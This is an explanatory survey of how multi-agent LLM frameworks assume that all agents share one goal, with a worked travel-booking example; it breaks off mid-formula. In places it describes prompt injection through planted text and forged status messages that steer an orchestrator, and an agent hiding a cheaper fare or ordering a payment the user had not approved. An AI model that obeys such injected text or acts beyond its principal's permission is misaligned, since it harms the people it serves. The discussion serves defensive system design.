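# The assumption that every agent shares the system's goal in multi-agent LLM frameworks

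## How multi-agent LLM systems are built and whom their agents serve

In a multi-agent LLM system, several agents, each running on a large language model (LLM), share the work on a task. Programmers usually build one with a framework, a library that carries messages between the agents and controls when each one acts. Most frameworks treat all agents as if they worked toward the same objective, and let each agent accept the others' reports and carry out their requests without checking. Computer scientists described this design choice in the 1980s and called it the benevolent agent assumption. How much harm it can do depends on how messages travel through the system and whom each agent works for.

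### From a request to a result

In this literature, an agent is an LLM that runs in a loop. It plans a step, acts through a tool such as a web browser or a code interpreter, observes the outcome, and plans again. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) don't count a program that sends one prompt to a model and prints the answer as an agent, because it has no such loop. They count a group of agents as a multi-agent system if the agents can affect what each other does or knows, even without exchanging messages, as when two agents edit the same calendar.

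Multi-agent systems usually have an orchestrator, an agent or ordinary program that directs the other agents. It divides the task and decides which agent acts next. *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in agent systems, describes this arrangement as one of the most widely used in practice.

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system of this type and follows one request through it. A user asks for a survey of last month's AI safety papers and a short slide presentation. The orchestrator writes a plan to search for abstracts, download the relevant papers, summarise them and make the slides. It then directs WebSurfer, an agent that operates a browser, to find and download the papers. WebSurfer performs one action at a time and reports the new state of the page with a screenshot and a written description. Another agent opens the downloaded files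 and extracts the relevant information, a third writes code to produce the slides, and a fourth runs the code and returns the result or an error. After each report, the orchestrator picks the next agent and instructs it, until it judges the task complete.

Fourney and colleagues compare the orchestrator's position to telephone technical support. The technician knows what to do but cannot touch the machine, and has to rely on the caller to press the keys and describe the screen. The orchestrator likewise relies on WebSurfer to act on the web page, and gets information about the page only from WebSurfer's reports.

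*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) separates the content that agents return, which it calls data, from metadata, meaning the status reports, error messages and progress updates that guide the system's next step. If an agent is asked to summarize a paper for a slide, the summary is data, and an error message such as "Download failed, login required" is metadata. The error message may never reach the user, but it determines whether the orchestrator retries, calls a different agent or gives up. An attacker who can forge a convincing error message can therefore influence which agent acts next, even if the system guards its data carefully.

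### Three topologies

A system's topology is which agents can send messages to which others. In practice it comes with a rule for choosing the next agent, and Triedman and colleagues examine three combinations of topology and rule.

The simplest arrangement is a fixed order, in which the programmer sets the sequence of agents in advance. Microsoft's *Understand agent orchestration* recommends this for step-by-step work in which each agent refines the previous one's output. In such a system, a false report can change what the next agent does, but not which agent acts next.

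A central orchestrator decides at each step what happens next, instead of following a fixed order. In this hub-and-spoke arrangement, the other agents report to the orchestrator, which combines their reports and sends out new instructions. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes the orchestrator as holding "global decision authority" over the collaboration. The other agents have much less authority, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) points out that they generally cannot see the full task. An agent that receives an odd instruction therefore often cannot judge whether it makes sense as part of the whole. The orchestrator's mistakes also reach every agent that depends on it.

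A more elaborate version gives the central orchestrator a written record to work from. In Magentic-One this is the task ledger, which the orchestrator fills in before any other agent acts. It lists the facts that are given or verified, the facts to look up, the facts to work out, and educated guesses. The orchestrator then adds a plan in plain language that assigns steps to agents. On every round after that it answers five questions, which make up a second record, the progress ledger:

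- Is the request fully satisfied?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should the orchestrator ask of that agent?

If the team loops or stalls, a counter goes up. Once it passes a threshold (two, in the experiments of Fourney and colleagues), the orchestrator works out what may have gone wrong, revises the ledger and the plan, and makes all the agents clear their working memory before it starts again. This is a good way to detect that a team is stuck, but it is less obviously suited to detecting that an agent is wrong, since none of the five questions is whether a report is true.

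The design has since become a ready-made component. Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced a stable version of it in July, alongside a fixed-order pattern and several others. Microsoft calls the orchestrator the manager and says that "everything between the goal and the answer is the manager's call," though the programmer chooses the agents and limits the number of rounds, stalls and resets.

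Topology measurably affects how far an error spreads. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which Jia and colleagues injected synthetic faults into three multi-agent architectures. Designs with feedback loops neutralised more than 40 percent of the faults that made a fixed pipeline collapse, and a stronger underlying model did not always make a system more robust. An agent with something to gain from a misleading report would be a different test, because it could adapt the report to whatever the feedback loop checks.

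### Principals and planted instructions

Every agent in the Magentic-One example works for the user who asked for the slides. That user is usually called the agents' principal, which means the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts and to whom others will ultimately attribute its actions.

An agent can have several principals, and the companies that train the underlying models have published how to rank them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, lists three: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users of those products. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar "chain of command". Instructions may come from OpenAI, developers or users, and each has an authority level. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more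 authority.

Rankings like these work only if the model can tell where an instruction came from. This is hard because an LLM takes in both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and a web page can contain sentences that look exactly like instructions. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material that an agent will read, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes, required models to treat quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs as untrusted data, and any instructions inside them as information. Attackers keep testing whether models follow this rule. Riegler and Gautam, whose figures Reid and colleagues cite, counted 506 injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Sixty were duplicate posts from a single actor, addressed to "AI agents reading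 this".

### A travel booking

Suppose a travel company runs a booking service with three agents. The planner, which is the orchestrator, takes the traveller's request and divides up the work. The request might be for a flight from Melbourne to Sydney that lands before nine on Tuesday morning and costs no more than $500. The airline's agent answers questions about seats and fares and can put a seat on hold. The payment agent can only charge the traveller's card. The travel company runs the planner and the payment agent, while the airline runs its own agent under a distribution agreement with the travel company.

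The planner asks the airline's agent for suitable flights. The airline's agent returns a flight number and a fare of $420, which are data, and a notice that the hold on the seat expires in ten minutes, which is metadata. The planner then instructs the payment agent to pay, which it does.

Nothing has gone wrong here, but the planner assumed a lot. The planner and the payment agent act for the traveller, within limits that the travel company sets, while the airline's agent acts for the airline. Both sides gain if the booking goes through, but a higher fare is better for the airline and worse for the traveller. The planner cannot tell from the message alone whether there was a $350 flight that the airline's agent did not mention, or whether the ten-minute limit is real or meant to hurry the sale.

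### Who governs the agents

Whether the planner has any other reason to rely on the airline's agent depends on what governance the two agents share. In a 2026 Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common. They define trust as a stance that one actor takes towards another, and trustworthiness as the property that warrants it. The tiers differ in how anyone could establish that an agent is trustworthy.

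Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent. The travel company would be in this position if it had built its own flight-search agent and never dealt with the airline's. Trust rests on provenance because the company knows where each agent came from, decides its objectives and permissions, and can change or stop it. The Gradient Institute's 2025 report covers only this case and lists among its premises that agents "operate within a trusted network of authenticated participants". Provenance establishes whose agent it is but not whether its reports are correct, and one owner's agents can still pass errors to each other.

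Even within one organisation, connected agents were less common in mid-2026 than the number of frameworks might suggest. Reid and colleagues consulted industry and found that organisations had plenty of agents but rarely designed them to work together. The main exception was coding tools, in which one agent starts several workers and gives each a part of the job. Customer-facing systems sometimes passed a query from one agent to another, but often only one agent was active at a time.

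*Federated governance* covers agents that several organisations deploy into a shared environment under agreed rules. Such a system is a mixed deployment, like the travel booking. The travel company cannot inspect the airline's agent or rewrite its instructions, so its trust in that agent depends on the framework that binds both companies. The contractual part of the framework covers obligations, liability and disputes. The technical part consists of common message formats and perhaps a shared system for identifying agents. If the airline's agent misstates a fare, the travel company can take it up with the airline, but people and lawyers work too slowly to stop the payment agent from paying first.

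Fully automated examples are still scarce. Agents from the firm Pactum negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, but humans still negotiate for the suppliers. Reid and colleagues extend the tier beyond whole organisations to any unit with its own governing authority, down to a single team, so the agents of two departments with competing budgets can belong to it even though one company owns them all.

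In *open environments* no central authority governs the interaction, and an agent may know nothing about the counterparties it meets. The planner would be in an open environment if it searched the web and found an unfamiliar agent offering seats to Sydney with no contract behind the offer. In this setting, an agent can trust a counterparty only after verification. Reid and colleagues advise treating any counterparty as a possible adversary, however cooperative it seems at first, because evidence from its behavior takes many interactions to build up and is easy for an adversary to manipulate.

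Work on verifying agents has begun. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the card issuer recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. Cryptographic standards for proving an agent's identity also exist, but Reid and colleagues find that there is still no public infrastructure that enough people trust to issue and check those identities. The gap is visible on Moltbook, where security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind the platform's more than 1.5 million agents.

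A company can also be wrong about which tier it is in. Reid and colleagues warn in particular about systems built to deal with a human customer or supplier. The travel company wrote its planner to take requests from people. If a traveller's personal agent submits the request instead, the planner is dealing with an agent that the travel company does not govern and may have no agreement about, even though the company has not changed its code.

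## What it means to assume that every agent shares the goal

The programmers of any multi-agent system have to decide what each agent may assume about the others. In the mid-1980s, distributed AI was a young field that studied how several programs could work on problems together. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) noted in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, a Stanford report that first appeared in December 1984, that virtually everyone in the field gave their agents "identical or non-conflicting goals".

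With no conflict between the agents, researchers could focus on how agents might best help one another with a common task, or avoid interfering with each other when they used the same resources. They expected a group to finish a task faster than one agent, or to manage tasks that one agent could not. They also assumed that the agents would exchange data and hypotheses and carry out any tasks the others requested, which Rosenschein and Genesereth called the benevolent agent assumption.

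Rosenschein and Genesereth thought the assumption of a shared goal left out most of the interesting cases. An automated secretary that arranges a meeting with another secretary has to represent its owner's wishes, even though both owners want the meeting to happen. Military vehicles from two allied armies may have different objectives and still have reason to cooperate. Even robots that build a space station together, with a single goal, can come into conflict over their separate tasks when fuel runs low or a part drifts away. Rosenschein and Genesereth proposed that agents in such situations should negotiate binding deals.

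### Two meanings of benevolence

Later researchers used "benevolent" in two senses. In *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, Mohamed and Huhns trace one to Rosenschein and Genesereth, whose benevolent agents have common or non-conflicting goals. They attribute the other to Castelfranchi, Jennings, Wooldridge and several others, for whom a benevolent agent accepts every request for help.

Rosenschein and Genesereth's description already includes carrying out requests. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, reason that because the agents have no conflicting goals, each will try to do whatever another asks of it.

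An agent that shares the system's goal won't always do what another agent asks, and an agent that does what it is asked may not share the goal. Suppose the planner in a travel-booking system loses its connection and sends the same payment instruction twice. The payment agent has already charged the card, so it refuses the second request because charging again would not serve the goal it shares with the planner. The airline's agent, by contrast, may answer every question and hold any seat on request, although the airline built it to sell seats at the highest fare it can get.

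LLM agents can help one another without sharing a goal. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found that agents with separate tasks and no shared reward often did so. Such help is not always what an agent's principal needs. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that "help whoever you are talking to" is the wrong objective for agents that negotiate with a vendor or screen incoming requests on someone's behalf. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to its legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one.

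An agent's reason for helping also matters. Castelfranchi, as summarised by Mohamed and Huhns, distinguished three ways in which one agent can adopt another's goal. In terminal adoption, the agent helps without seeking any benefit to itself. In instrumental adoption, it helps because it benefits, as a farmer feeds chickens in order to eat them. In cooperative adoption, it helps because the two agents share the goal. The airline's agent helps the planner instrumentally, so the planner can expect it to stop helping when doing so no longer benefits the airline, for instance when the planner asks whether another airline is cheaper.

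According to Mohamed and Huhns, Durfee and colleagues objected in 1987 that agents with a shared goal should not count as benevolent. Such an agent is selfish, they argued, because it acts only to achieve its own interpretation of the goal. The word "interpretation" is important because two agents can receive the same goal in the same words and still pursue different things.

### Teams and separate interests

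Economists had already studied groups that do share a goal. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, wanted to analyse organisations mathematically and began with a particularly simple kind, which he called a team. Radner (2018), who developed the theory with him, defines a team in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs. Its members control different decisions and may base them on different information.

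In symbols, let x be the state of the world. Agent i observes some part of it, yᵢ, and follows a rule that turns what it observes into an action, aᵢ. Its utility uᵢ is a number that measures how good the outcome is by its own standard. In a team, every agent has the same utility:

uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ, x) = U(a₁, …, aₙ, x) for every agent i.

The team's problem is to find the rules, one per agent, that maximize the expected value of U. If one agent lowers U, it lowers its own utility by the same amount, so it has no reason to work against the others. The economist Theodore Groves concludes that the standard team problem involves no incentive problem because the agents have no conflict of interest.

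The problem is still hard because the members have separate information. *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023) describes this as the fundamental difference between a team's decision and a centralised one, and credits Radner with early results on how "person-by-person optimality" relates to team optimality. A set of rules is person-by-person optimal if no single member could raise U by changing its own rule. Suppose one agent books a flight and another books a hotel, each for either Tuesday or Wednesday. The bookings are worth 10 to the traveller if both are for Tuesday, 8 if both are for Wednesday, and nothing if the days differ. If both agents have settled on Wednesday, neither can raise the value by changing only its own booking, so they stay at 8 even though both would prefer 10.

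LLM teams lose much more than this in practice. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built decision problems from legal, financial, medical and software documents. For each problem they identified a small set of facts that were all necessary and together sufficient to settle the answer. They gave all the facts to one model, or divided them among several agents with a shared payoff and let a coordinator question the agents one at a time. In a tax problem, one agent might know only that a worker called George received $5,012. Across eight models and twelve collections of documents, dividing the facts lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find their facts in the source material.

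These drops reflect several changes, including a different way of reaching the final decision, so they do not measure the effect of communication alone. But the coordinator's questions contributed to the drop on the financial problems. Although the agents had nothing to gain by withholding information, the questions were sometimes too narrow to bring out what they knew. Teams did better when Park and colleagues broadened or removed the questions.

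When agents serve different parties, each agent has its own uᵢ, and there need not be any U. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* describes agents whose designers gave them no global notion of utility, "not even an implicit one". An outside observer could add up the utilities and call the sum U, but the agents still wouldn't be a team, because in general none of them would accept a lower utility just to raise the sum. If the traveller pays $420 for a seat she could have had for $350, she is $70 worse off and the airline is $70 better off, so the sum is unchanged.

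*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same contrast to LLM agents and describes a system with aligned payoffs as essentially a cooperative game. (Game theorists more often call this a common-interest game, and use "cooperative" for games in which players can make binding agreements.)

Rosenschein and Genesereth's phrase "non-conflicting goals" also covers a case in between, where the agents' utilities differ but one combination of actions is best for everyone. For example, two agents booking seats for different travellers don't conflict when the plane is half empty. They do conflict when only one seat remains, even though neither agent's goal has changed. So a programmer who finds the goals compatible has checked them only for the circumstances she had in mind.

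### Distributed problem solving and multi-agent systems

Distributed AI divided along the same line. In the branch called distributed problem solving, researchers started with a problem and asked how several computers could solve it together. Durfee and Rosenschein recall in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* that, because these researchers had programmed all the agents themselves, they took for granted that the agents would share tasks, keep promises and communicate truthfully.

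The Contract Net, an early method for distributing tasks, shows how this worked. An agent with a task to hand out announces it to the others. Each eligible agent that receives the announcement replies with an honest bid stating how well it expects to do the job, and the best bidder gets the task. Agents do these jobs for one another without payment or any other incentive.

Researchers in the other branch, multi-agent systems, typically assumed only that each agent would act for its own benefit, not that it would be honest or helpful. They asked which rules and incentives would lead agents to tell the truth or share resources fairly. Durfee and Rosenschein compare two projects on the same task, in which several agents each construct part of a joint plan. In one, the researchers studied how efficiently the agents coordinated and what happened when messages arrived late or not at all. In the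 other, Ephrati and Rosenschein ignored delays and studied what happened when some agents were manipulative and insincere.

Durfee and Rosenschein point out that agents with a common goal can also distract each other and work at cross purposes, so an observer could not tell from their behaviour whether agents share a goal. In the Contract Net, for example, an important task can go unclaimed because the agents suited to it are busy with work that others could have done.

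Agents can share a goal at one level and disagree at another, so looking at their goals does not settle the matter either. Representatives of a union and an employer, for example, both want a contract but disagree about its terms. Durfee and Rosenschein also consider defining distributed problem solving by its central designer, who can give all the agents the same goal. They then have to ask how much of each agent the designer must specify, because a designer who wrote only the rules that all the agents obey would not specify their goals.

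The term "multi-agent system" now covers both branches, a change Durfee and Rosenschein were already complaining about. In the older usage, Magentic-One does distributed problem solving, as do other systems in which one developer builds all the agents for one task. The travel booking is a multi-agent system in the narrower sense, because one of its agents belongs to the airline. A programmer could build both with the same framework, and the code might not show that the second requires different assumptions.

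### Four claims inside the assumption

Recent work still combines several beliefs in one phrase. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes a protocol for agents with different principals, explains that agents under a single principal can assume the others are "correct, well-intentioned, and following the same policies". An agent can be well-intentioned and incorrect, however, and it can follow a policy that produces bad results when every other agent follows it too. It helps to divide the assumption into four claims. The division is new here, not a standard one from the literature:

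- The *common-goal claim* is that the participants' goals are identical or do not conflict.
- The *reliable-report claim* is that an agent can take what another agent tells it as true.
- The *inherited-authority claim* is that a request from a participating agent carries the principal's permission.
- The *composition claim* is that a group is aligned if each of its members is. An agent or group is aligned if it aims at what its principal wants.

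Each claim can fail in the travel-booking system while the other three hold.

First, the common-goal claim can fail while the others hold. Suppose the airline's agent did keep quiet about a suitable $350 flight when it offered the one for $420. Everything it said is true, and the fare is within the traveller's limit, so the payment agent can properly charge her card. The composition claim also holds, because it concerns only groups in which every member is aligned. The traveller still overpays by $70, because she and the airline share the goal of completing the booking but not the goal of a low fare. The planner could verify everything in the offer without discovering that she is overpaying.

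For the remaining failures, suppose the travel company replaces the airline's agent with its own search agent, which reads the airline's website and works only for the traveller. This agent misses the second page of results and reports that the cheapest suitable flight costs $420. The traveller again pays $70 too much, but nobody's interests conflict. Only the reliable-report claim has failed, because she authorised the purchase and the group as a whole was still aiming at the cheapest suitable flight, which it would have bought if the report had been right.

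Wooldridge and Jennings list veracity, the assumption that an agent will not *knowingly* communicate false information, separately from benevolence. The search agent did not lie, and it satisfies both assumptions. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) expresses a common view when it says that agents report truthfully if their incentives are fully aligned. This is reasonable as a claim about lying, although an agent that expects the planner to overreact to a small risk might serve the shared goal better by playing the risk down. The claim does not extend to mistakes, because an agent with fully aligned incentives can still fail to read the second page. Most frameworks leave messages unverified, according to *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (2025), and in those frameworks an honest mistake spreads as easily as a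 lie would.

Now suppose that the search agent finds the $350 flight, but the traveller has told the planner to check with her before paying. The search agent, which never saw that instruction, asks the payment agent to charge the card because the hold on the seat is about to expire. The payment agent does so because the request came from another of the company's agents. The flight and the details are correct, and all the agents are trying to get her the seat she asked for, but she hasn't yet given them permission to buy it. She may be happy with the purchase, or she may no longer want the flight because her meeting has moved to Wednesday.

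The composition claim can fail through ordinary caution. The planner has good reason to think the traveller would pay a little more to be safe, so it asks for flights that land by 8:30 instead of nine. The search agent treats 8:30 as the deadline and, for the same reason, considers only flights that land by eight. This rules out the $350 flight, which lands at 8:20, and the planner buys one that lands at 7:50 for $480. The traveller wanted a half-hour margin, but each agent added one, and the second cost her another $130. The times and fares in the search agent's report were accurate, and the purchase was within her limit.

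This is a misunderstanding, since the planner could have explained that 8:30 already included a margin, but it will recur on every booking. Together the agents will allow more margin than the traveller wants, although neither agent prefers this. Replacing either agent with a better-aligned one would not help, because both are already aligned.

A remedy for one of these failures may have no effect on another. A second search would probably find the missing page of results, but it would not show the payment agent whether the traveller had agreed to pay. A rule that only the planner may order payments would have prevented the early charge but not the doubled margin.

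### Trust, trustworthiness and alignment

Writers on multi-agent systems often say that agents "trust" each other when they mean that the agents have the same owner or goal. For an agent that has to act, trust in Reid and colleagues' sense is a decision to rely on another agent for a particular purpose, whether or not that agent is trustworthy.

That decision depends on the stakes as well as on the other agent. Suppose the planner finds an unfamiliar agent that offers a seat $80 cheaper than the best alternative. If the offer is genuine the traveller saves $80, and if it is false she loses her $420 payment. Where p is the probability that the offer is genuine, relying on it pays on average only if 80p is greater than 420(1 − p), which means that p must be above 84 percent. If she could recover all but $20 of a payment for a false offer, 20 percent would be enough. The other agent is equally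 trustworthy in both cases, but the planner could reasonably trust it in one and not in the other. (Systems that compute trust scores for agents estimate something like p, and still have to choose the threshold.)

Alignment, by contrast, concerns what the other agent aims at. Durfee, in *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning*, writes that a group needs coherence, meaning its agents want to work together, and competence, meaning they know how to do it well. The search agent that missed the second page was aligned but not competent, so it was not a trustworthy source of fares. The airline's agent could be trustworthy about fares without being aligned with the traveller, if the airline had to honour every fare its agent quoted and had therefore built it to quote them correctly. The planner should then rely on that agent for the price of a seat but not for advice about which seat to buy.

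An agent can be aligned, correct and trusted without having authority. The search agent that asked for the early payment was aligned with the traveller and right about the flight, and the payment agent trusted it. But whether the search agent could order the payment depended on what the traveller had permitted, and the payment agent could not learn that by studying the search agent.

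## How orchestration frameworks rely on the assumption, and when it is justified

A programmer can adopt the shared-goal assumption without deciding to, because it comes with the sample prompts and default settings of the common frameworks. CAMEL, AutoGen and MetaGPT date from 2023. Microsoft has since replaced AutoGen with its Agent Framework, and other current frameworks include CrewAI and LangChain's LangGraph. Their makers revise them often, so a statement about a default holds only for a given date or version. A sample in a guide is weaker evidence than a default, because it shows only what the makers suggest, and users may ignore it.

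### What role prompts contain

In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) set out to replace the person who normally keeps a chatbot on task with a second LLM. One agent plays a user who gives instructions, and the other plays an assistant who carries them out. Each starts with a system prompt, standing instructions that precede the conversation. The assistant's prompt includes the sentence "We share a common interest in collaborating to successfully complete a task," which is the shared-goal assumption in plain English. The assumption was true in their experiments because they studied only cooperative settings. Under the same prompt, the assistant must help, but must decline honestly if it lacks the ability or has moral or legal reasons not to comply.

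Later frameworks state the assumption less explicitly. A CrewAI programmer gives each agent a role, a goal and a backstory, and CrewAI adds its own instructions about formatting and behaviour. *CrewAI Slices, Prompts and Control*, a page on the company's forum, reproduces some of the templates. One puts "Your personal goal is" before the programmer's text. Another, for groups of agents that start work after a chat with the user, calls for a response that fits "both the immediate task and the crew's overall goals". CrewAI's *Collaboration* guide for version 1.15.11 includes a sample task with instructions for a writer agent to work with its teammates to ensure accuracy and quality. None of these examples covers a teammate with a different goal.

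*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) simulates a software company whose product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester each have their own goal and constraints. A programmer who divides the work like this also relies on the composition claim, because the separate goals have to add up to what the user wanted. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) presents it as an advantage that programmers can develop, test and maintain each agent separately. This makes the code easier to manage, but testing a writer and an editor separately doesn't show what the two will publish together. Reid and colleagues use the term "task verification gap" for cases where no agent compares the system's output with the user's overall task.

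### A goal made of text

In reinforcement learning, the members of a team share a goal in an exact sense, because each learns to increase the same numerical reward. This reward plays the part of the common utility U in team theory. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego, 2026) points out that LLM agents have no equivalent. A prompt states an intention in words, and nothing in the running system computes how well the agents are fulfilling it.

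In symbols, agent i's next message or action, aᵢ, is a sample from the model's probability distribution π:

aᵢ ~ π( · | pᵢ, hᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the agent's prompt and hᵢ is everything it has received since, such as messages and tool results. U does not appear. The model's developers trained it with rewards, which is largely why it follows prompts, but they finished before anyone wrote these prompts. Saying that two agents share a goal therefore usually means that p₁ and p₂ contain similar instructions and that the model interprets them similarly.

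Two agents can have identical instructions that differ somewhat from what their principal asked for. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a person proposes a trading bot for the stock market. A third agent, prompted to be creative and imaginative, turns the idea into a bot that monitors social media for comments about a stock and trades on their tone. Both working agents receive this version, most of which the person never asked for.

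The instructions pᵢ stay the same while the conversation hᵢ keeps growing, so they can also lose influence over the agent. In early trials, Li and colleagues saw the assistant start giving orders, or repeat its instructions instead of carrying them out. They therefore included lines such as "Never forget our task!" in their prompts.

Liss and colleagues tried to supply the missing goal with an external control program. They simulated 60,425 visits to a financial firm's website, in which one agent tried to persuade another, playing a sceptical visitor, to contact an adviser. When the site's agent had only a system prompt, 46.1 percent of visitors did so. The figure rose to 78.1 percent when the program chose the persuasion strategy and tracked the visitor's intentions. This is weak evidence that the agents came to share an aim, because the target was the outcome the firm wanted, and Liss and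 colleagues acknowledge that some visitors would do better to research on their own. The program also limited the resistance score that the visitor could report in each turn, and a fall in that score was part of the definition of success.

### Shared transcripts and unchecked reports

In an AutoGen group chat, a manager picks the next speaker, collects its response and broadcasts it, so every agent has the same context. Microsoft kept this arrangement in Agent Framework. Microsoft's description as of April 2026 is that each agent has its own session, but the orchestrator copies every response to all the other agents before the next turn. MetaGPT's agents post to a common pool that any of them can read. To avoid overload, each agent subscribes to the messages that matter to its role, so the architect follows the product manager's documents and can mostly ignore the tester's.

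As of May 2026, LangChain's *Subagents* describes a much narrower default. The supervisor, LangChain's name for an orchestrator, sends a task to a subagent, which starts with an empty context and returns only its final message. Programmers can choose to start the subagent with the whole conversation instead.

Each design relies in a different way on agents' reports being reliable. A shared transcript lets every agent notice a mistake, but it also exposes every agent to that mistake, and nothing in it distinguishes verified statements from guesses. A LangChain supervisor receives a subagent's report without the work behind it, so it is less exposed to stray errors but has less to check the report against. LangChain warns that a subagent may do the research and then leave the results out of its final message.

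Status reports matter most when they control what happens next. AutoGen's built-in assistant has instructions to reply "TERMINATE" when it has completed every task, and the program then stops. In one of Microsoft's samples for Agent Framework, the turn passes from a researcher to a writer once the researcher's message contains "i have finished". Another sample ends the chat when the reviewer's message contains "approve". It would also end if the reviewer wrote "I cannot approve this", because the code only searches for those letters. Even a better test would usually establish only what the agent had reported. Triedman and colleagues observe that such systems trust sub-agents to report their status correctly, and they exploited this trust to attack AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT.

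Of these frameworks, MetaGPT has the most checking built in. Its agents exchange documents in fixed formats, and the engineer agent has to test its code before moving on, with up to three retries. Hong and colleagues added the tests because agent reviews in their first version had missed errors. On MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, the tests raised the success rate by 5.4 percentage points. However, the engineer agent writes these tests itself, so if it misreads the requirements, the code and the tests may both contain the same mistake.

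Elsewhere, checks are mostly optional. CrewAI lets programmers write "guardrail" functions that validate one task's output before the next task receives it. Wu and colleagues used AutoGen to build a supply-chain assistant in which a Safeguard agent inspects a Writer agent's code before a third agent runs it. They compared this design with a single agent that did both jobs, using 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe. Separating the jobs improved detection of unsafe code. The F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, rose by 8 percent with GPT-4 and 35 percent with the weaker GPT-3.5.

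They also built a chess game in which a board agent checked every move against the rules. When they removed that agent and instead told the players to make sure both sides' moves were legal, illegal moves disrupted the games. At least with the models of 2023, the instruction was not an adequate substitute for a separate rule-checker.

### Requests, credentials and identity

In LangChain's basic pattern, one line of code passes the supervisor's task to the subagent labelled as a message from the user. Companies such as OpenAI train their models to rank instructions by source, so this label can give the supervisor's words the same standing as a person's. The pattern therefore relies on the inherited-authority claim. If the supervisor decides on its own that a payment would be useful, the subagent may receive an instruction to pay that looks exactly like one from the traveller.

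AutoGen's agents reply by default to any message from another agent, until some condition ends the exchange. The built-in user proxy agent stands in for a person. If the person provides no input, the proxy typically executes whatever code the assistant agent has sent and returns the result. The programmer can instead require a person's input at every round. LangChain also lets a subagent pause to ask the user, but the programmer has to add the pause.

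CrewAI is stricter about which agents may delegate. In version 1.15.11, agents can delegate tasks to one another only if the programmer turns delegation on, and CrewAI suggests leaving it off for specialists. The delegation tool has fields for the task, the context and the coworker who should do it, but none for who approved the task. Reid and colleagues find that agents tend to assume such requests are approved.

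The guides cover credentials in much less detail. In Microsoft's samples, every agent uses the same connection to the model service, opened with one credential. Microsoft warns developers to think carefully before using the default credential in production, but the warning does not recommend a separate credential for each agent. CrewAI gives a new project a single settings file beside its folder of agents. In *Building CrewAI agents*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer called imaxxs asked how to manage keys and identities. Another member suggested storing the keys in that type of file, and the reply was that this might work for a prototype but not for production. This is only one exchange, and a shared file doesn't prove that every agent can use every key in it.

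Sharing a connection to a model is also much less dangerous than sharing access to a bank account. The programmer still decides which tools each agent gets. In MetaGPT, for instance, the product manager can search the web and the engineer can run code. This limits what an agent can do by itself, but an agent without a tool may still be able to ask one that has it to use it.

An agent can have an identity without having its own permissions. CrewAI's *Fingerprinting* describes a unique identifier that every agent receives automatically and that programmers cannot override. This identifier can help an auditor trace which agent made a payment. To prevent the payment, the system would also need a record of what that agent may do, and would have to check that record before the payment goes through.

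### The case for the assumption under one owner

Relying on the assumption is reasonable when one organisation runs every agent. The organisation writes all the prompts, so it can make them compatible, and it can read the logs and correct an agent that misunderstands. No agent has an outside owner who would benefit from a misleading report. Reid and colleagues treat a vendor and its customer as jointly deploying a single agent, so by their definition, hiring a vendor to run an agent doesn't change this.

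Checks also add time and expense. As of November 2026, LangChain's *Multi-agent* compares several designs by how often they call a model. Buying a coffee takes four calls if the supervisor delegates to a subagent and gets the result back, and three if a specialist answers the user directly. If the user orders a second coffee, the totals rise to eight and five. The supervisor's extra call is a natural place to check the subagent's work, but it happens whether or not anything is wrong, and a separate reviewer would add more calls.

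Some checks take almost no effort. Reid and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that passes a contractor's travel request to a booking agent. If the chatbot sends the request as a sentence, the booking agent may guess the departure city and book from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to send a form, the booking agent can see that the departure airport is blank, so it stops and asks. A form catches missing information more easily than false information, because a wrong airport still fills the box.

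Excessive suspicion also blocks useful work. CrewAI lists agents that ask too many questions among the faults a programmer may need to fix, and recommends giving them more context and clearer roles. That advice is sensible when the agents really do share a goal. False alarms also add up quickly. If a reviewer wrongly stops 3 percent of correct reports, the chance of completing a task with 20 correct reports without an interruption is only 0.97²⁰, or about 54 percent.

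Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how these quantities compare. Let e be the share of reports that are wrong, d the share of wrong reports that the check catches, and L the loss from acting on one. Let c be the cost of running the check, f the share of correct reports that it stops, and b the cost of each such interruption. The check pays if

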